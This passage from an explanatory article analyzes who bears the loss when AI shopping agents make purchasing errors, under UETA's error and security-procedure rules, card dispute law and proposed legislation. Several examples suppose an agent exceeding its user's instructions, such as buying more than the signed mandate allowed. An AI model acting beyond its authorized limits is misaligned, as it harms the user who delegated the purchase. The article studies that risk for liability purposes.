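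Regulation E does not protect business accounts, and a different law governs credit cards. That law lets cardholders dispute some charges for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This would help if the shop sent the wrong sneakers, but it is less clear that it would help if the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered.

### Errors in electronic contracts

The user may also try to cancel the purchase itself. Nearly every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model law on electronic records and contracts. Section 10 of the act deals with errors. Arizona's version of that section, for example, is *44-7010. Effect of change or error* (Arizona Legislature).

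Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to take account of such abilities.

Section 10 gives a way out to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Suppose a buyer types 1,000 instead of 100 in an order form, and the seller's system accepts the order without offering a chance to correct it. The buyer can avoid the order by meeting three conditions:

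- The buyer promptly tells the seller about the error and that the order was unintended.
- The buyer takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the seller says so.
- The buyer has not used the goods or received any benefit from them.

The seller can't remove this right by contract. But the right does not apply if the system showed the order on a confirmation screen before accepting it, because the buyer then had a chance to correct it. The drafters intended this exception as an incentive for sellers to build such screens, so the Act in effect encourages staged execution. However, the exception depends only on the buyer having had that chance, regardless of whether people notice errors on such screens.

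The rule protects a person who makes a mistake when dealing with a seller's machine. Shopping agents create the reverse problem, a mistake by the buyer's own machine. According to the comments, this part of section 10 covers only errors by individuals. An error by an electronic agent falls under the parties' contract and the general law of mistake, unless a separate rule on security procedures applies.

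The law of mistake helps a buyer most when the seller had reason to know that something was wrong. A shop that receives an order for 1,000 pairs of sneakers from a household might have to accept a cancellation. If an agent orders one pair in the wrong size, however, the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the buyer usually has to rely on the shop's return policy, which in AP2's sample allows 30 days.

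The rule on security procedures could give AP2's limits some legal force. If two parties agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of any error the other would have detected by following it. The rule covers errors by both machines and people. If a shop agreed to check AP2 mandates, skipped the check and accepted an order for two pairs, the buyer could argue that the rule applies. A court would first have to accept that the mandate is a security procedure in the Act's sense and that the error arose in a transmission between the parties. The rule would not help with the wrong shoe size in a signed mandate, because the check would not have detected it.

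### Who should bear the loss

Banks and regulators disagree about the remaining cases or have not yet taken a position. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider chooses the model and the safeguards and can spread the cost of rare errors over many users. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's rule on security procedures follows similar reasoning, putting the risk on whoever was best placed to avoid the error.

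That principle does not always make the provider pay. A user may give a vague request, or approve a mandate that clearly shows the wrong size. If the provider had to pay in every such case, it might ask for confirmation at every step, and users would give most of those prompts little attention. It would be fairer for the provider to pay when the limits it drafted contradict the request, the seller or payment company to pay when it ignores a signed limit, and the user to pay when the purchase matches the request.

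Such a rule would require a reliable copy of the original request, but the provider holding that copy would often be the party with the most to lose from it. Luitel proposes that the provider preserve the request in records that reveal any later change, and show the user the limits derived from it before the agent starts. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority to an agent. But Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the user's request to the shop's and payment service's records.
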